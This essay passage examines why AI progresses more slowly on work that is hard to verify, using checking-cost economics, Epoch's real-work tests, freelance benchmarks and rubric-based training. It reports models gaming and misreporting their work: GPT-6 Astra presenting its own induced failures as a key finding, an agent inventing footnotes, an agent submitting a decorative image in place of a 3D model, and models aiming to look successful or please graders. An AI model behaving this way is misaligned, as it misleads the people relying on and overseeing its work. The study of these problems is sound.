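Money alone removes only the first of these causes, though it may help indirectly with the others. A laboratory can age paint faster with heat and salt, for example, but such shortcuts can mislead, as they did with the heart drugs. Developers can get around some disagreements by letting each customer decide what counts as good, which works for the style of a company's reports but not for whether a prison sentence is fair. So AI will probably take over work that is merely expensive to check long before it takes over the rest.

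Many tasks are partly checkable. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) points out that anyone can click on a web address from a model to test whether it is real. They also have to read the page to learn whether it supports the model's claim.

Cunningham (2025) predicts in *LLM verification* that documents will come with checklists filled in by AI models. The checklist for a tax return could show that the return satisfies each rule, and the one for a legal memo could show that its citations are accurate. This seems likely to help with tax returns, but an item such as "the central idea is novel" would just give the reader another AI judgement to check.

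### When checking costs more than doing

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of checking is replacing the cost of doing as the main limit on useful automation. They expect more computing and data to keep making AI work cheaper, while checking depends on people's time and experience. In their theory, each task has to pass two tests. AI must be able to do it for less than a person's wage, and somebody must be able to verify the result for less than a firm is willing to pay for that. This gives four zones:

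| | Checking is affordable | Checking is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is cheaper than a person** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **A person is cheaper than AI** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

They write the cost of checking a task as

cost of checking = wage × time until the truth is known / experience.

The time a mistake takes to come to light matters because the person who approved the work is responsible for it until then. Experience reduces the cost of checking because an expert can often foresee the outcome, but experts also charge more. Suppose the truth takes four hours to emerge and a junior checker earns $50 an hour. The check costs $200. An expert with four times the experience needs only one hour, so at $150 an hour the check costs $150. If demand for checkers doubles the expert's pay, the expert's check costs $300, which is more than the junior's.

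The formula probably overestimates the harm from long waits. An investor who must wait eight years to learn whether a company succeeds can wait on fifty companies at once.

The main argument doesn't depend on the exact formula, though. Suppose a person charges $400 for a report, an AI system writes one for $5, and checking it takes $150 of an expert's time. If every AI report is good, automation saves 61%. Making the AI free would raise that only to 62.5%. If only one AI report in four is good enough, the firm needs four reports and four checks on average, which cost $620, so hiring the person is cheaper.

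Cunningham sketches a related model from the economics of search, in which somebody has several ideas and pays to learn what each is worth. Suppose an idea is worth anything from $0 to $100, with every value equally likely. The best approach is to keep checking ideas until one is good enough, with a lower standard when checks are expensive. After subtracting the cost of the checks, the average return is:

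| Cost of one check | With one idea | With 100 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| $18 | $32 | $40 |
| $2 | $48 | $80 |
| $0.02 | $50 | $98 |

Going from one idea to a hundred adds $48 when checks are almost free, but only $8 when each check costs $18. A machine that produces many ideas is therefore worth much more to someone who can check them cheaply.

The $18 row also shows why a company might stop checking. If it used the first idea without checking, it would make $50 on average, more than it could make by checking any number of ideas. But if one idea in ten causes a $1,000 loss, using an unchecked idea loses $55 on average. The company still has a reason to skip the check if somebody else bears the loss.

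Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use a lot of unverified AI work, and call the harm to other people a "Trojan Horse" externality. Murray writes in *Seeing real value from AI* that companies often ship AI-written code that nobody has fully reviewed. Firms can automate work without checking it, so the cost of checking limits only how much they can automate while knowing that the results are good. Catalini and colleagues' theory also treats unverified AI work as adding nothing to output, which is too strong, because an unreviewed program may still work.

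The number of people who can check work could also shrink. People learn to judge work partly by doing routine versions of it, and Catalini and colleagues worry that AI will take over the jobs where juniors learn. According to Murray, their paper cites research that found employment fell by around 16% among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. Other causes may have contributed, and it is too early to tell whether there will be fewer experts as a result.

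### Testing AI on real work

Training on checkable tasks might still improve a model's work on tasks that people can't check well. A model that has learned to look for gaps in its proofs may also look for gaps in a legal argument. If such skills carry over far enough, developers can improve models on hard-to-check tasks without grading their answers.

Epoch has tested models on its own work, with people grading the results. In February its researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three of his tasks, and they failed all of them. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article with missing graphs and unsupported explanations, and after about forty comments from Ho it still had so many errors that he would rather have started again. ChatGPT's browser agent copied another article into a publishing tool but made up the footnotes. Anyone could have caught the made-up footnotes by comparing the two versions, so the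 difficulty of checking can't explain every failure.

Epoch later turned this into a regular test. In October it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria for a human employee's work. Models generally did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

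Hong and colleagues count 65% as a failure because a manager would have sent back every one of those pieces of work. They had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first try. Removing the tasks AI can do from a test will always make AI look unready.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results. None of six newer models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests they would be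 unreliable judges.

Two models with the same index score performed quite differently on Epoch's work, so benchmark skill didn't carry over evenly. Something the benchmarks don't measure makes a large difference, and it might be how each company trained its model for office work. Some of the gap could also be chance, because there are few tasks.

AI skill is uneven even between two fields with good automatic checks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on the software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

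AI agents have improved faster on paid freelance work, but from a lower base. The Remote Labor Index has agents attempt projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the results. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's success rate has risen from 2.5% to 15.8%, the latter achieved by Claude Fable 5. Freelance projects are probably easier to judge than most work inside a company, and agents still fail most of them. On one design job, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a good-looking picture of a bathroom and submitted it, but its 3D model was malformed. The researchers tried building an AI judge and concluded that human judges are still necessary.

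Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sees a similar divide. Its *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 models would have an even chance of completing some software tasks that would take a person years or decades, as long as the work was easy to verify and needed few new ideas. But its *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that "barely try at all" on the tasks that are hardest to check, mostly conceptual work and writing. It attributes a related problem, that models aim to look successful, mainly to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training. This is one experienced user's impression, but it raises the possibility that models' abilities carried over to hard-to-check tasks and the models don't reliably use them there, which Epoch's scores can't rule out.

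None of these results separates carry-over from other causes of improvement. Developers change many things between one model and the next, so an improvement in writing could come from training on mathematics, from more human text, or from training on writing itself. A cleaner test would be to train one base model on mathematics and code alone, and have people grade its open-ended work from before and after that training.

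### Progress that nobody notices

Models could also be improving at hard-to-check work without anyone noticing, because people tend to ask only whether the result is good enough to use, and a model can improve without reaching that point.

An informal experiment with 12 models released over three years shows how this can happen. Each model tried three times to reproduce an early experiment on debate, in which two AI players reveal pixels of a handwritten digit to persuade a judge that can see only six of them. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct program. Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, when most of them worked. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. GPT-4.1 and o3 came close, with mistakes such as a missing minus sign that made the lying player cooperate with the honest one.

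Simple arithmetic produces the same jump. If a program needs all 14 parts to be right, and each part is right with the same independent probability, the chance that the whole program works is:

| Chance that each part is right | Chance that all 14 are right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 95% | 49% |
| 99% | 87% |

The researcher adds that the task would have looked impossible to check in 2023, because early attempts were so bad that a grader would have found it almost impossible to tell better ones from worse. Some tasks that look uncheckable today may become checkable once models produce better attempts.

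This is a good reason to be careful with results like Epoch's, where a model can go from meeting 65% of the criteria to 82% and still fail every task. It is weaker evidence about tasks that are hard to check because people disagree or have to wait for results. The debate experiment was already published, and anyone who understood it could write the 14 requirements. Nobody can write such a list for an unsolved AI safety problem if researchers don't agree on what a solution would look like.

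### Can written criteria do the job?

Rubrics let developers train on open-ended work directly, without relying on carry-over. A model trained against a fixed rubric tends to learn how to please the marker, as Mahmoud and colleagues found with medical and science questions. Motwani and colleagues tried to prevent this by changing the target during training:

1. The model writes several stories for the same prompt.
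2. A frozen copy of the original model compares every pair of stories on one criterion. A story's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so one that beats five of seven rivals gets 0.71.
3. Every 100 steps, the program adds another criterion. The newest one counts for half of the total score, and the older ones share the other half.

The method depends on the model judging stories better than it writes them. Motwani and colleagues tested this by having small models choose the best of their own stories. The chosen stories were better than a single attempt even when the model had only two to choose from, and the advantage grew with more stories and with a larger model.

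Training then turned that advantage into better writing. Human readers preferred stories from the model trained with the new method to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On a separate fiction benchmark, with GPT-5.2 as the judge, the same trained model won 73.9% of comparisons with the original, while a model trained on a fixed rubric won 57.5%. The fixed-rubric model's scores on its rubric kept rising during training, but its stories did not steadily improve. The new method was still producing gains after 1,000 steps, and it also beat fixed rubrics on a test of health questions.

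This is encouraging because people preferred the trained model's stories even though no people graded stories during training. But the model had only 4 billion parameters, and its stories were compared only with those of the same model before training, so the experiment doesn't show that rubrics could take a leading model beyond good human writers. People also already know a fair amount about what makes a story good. A rubric for a new scientific theory could ask for clarity and consistency, but a wrong theory may also have both.

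### Will companies pay to solve this?

If skills learned on checkable work carry over well to work that is hard to check, or if rubrics are good enough, developers can keep improving AI at that work with existing methods, and they have little commercial reason to fund oversight research. If neither is true, the valuable tasks that AI can't yet do reliably are mostly ones that nobody can check well. Developers would then have a strong reason to fund the research, because whoever learns to check those tasks could earn a great deal.

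Developers' statements suggest that they don't know whether skills learned on checkable work will carry over to other work. Amodei's 90% means that he expects current approaches to get most of the way, but his main long-term doubt is about hard-to-verify tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model's better documents and presentations partly to "targeted training for professional environments", so OpenAI wasn't relying only on skills carrying over from mathematics and code. That training could have used human judgements, rubrics or automatic tests. Microsoft Research took part in Motwani and colleagues' work on rubrics, which also suggests that companies are working on training for hard-to-verify tasks.

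Software engineers in the United States earn far more in total than writers do, which makes it harder to interpret AI's slower progress in writing. Epoch gives figures of about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000. Multiplying these gives roughly $226 billion a year for software and $25 billion for writing. Developers would have put more effort into code even if essays were just as easy to grade, so the difficulty of checking may explain only part of the gap in progress.

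Some people argue that the difficulties of automating alignment research will also hold up profitable work, so companies will spend heavily to overcome them. This seems right for work whose faults customers eventually notice. For example, a company whose AI gives bad advice on inventory will lose clients when their warehouses fill up with unsold stock.

The incentive is weaker where customers can't tell good work from bad, even later. A convincing report then sells as well as a correct one, and training a model to be convincing is easier. Catalini thinks AI companies could profit by taking on legal and financial responsibility for their systems' mistakes, which he calls "liability as a service". That would give a seller a reason to find faults its customers can't see, provided the faults emerge in time for somebody to make a claim.

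When an AI system writes the argument that a new model is safe to release, the customer is the developer. The developer has good reason to want the argument to be right, but it also makes money by releasing the model sooner, and it may not find out that the argument was wrong until after the release.
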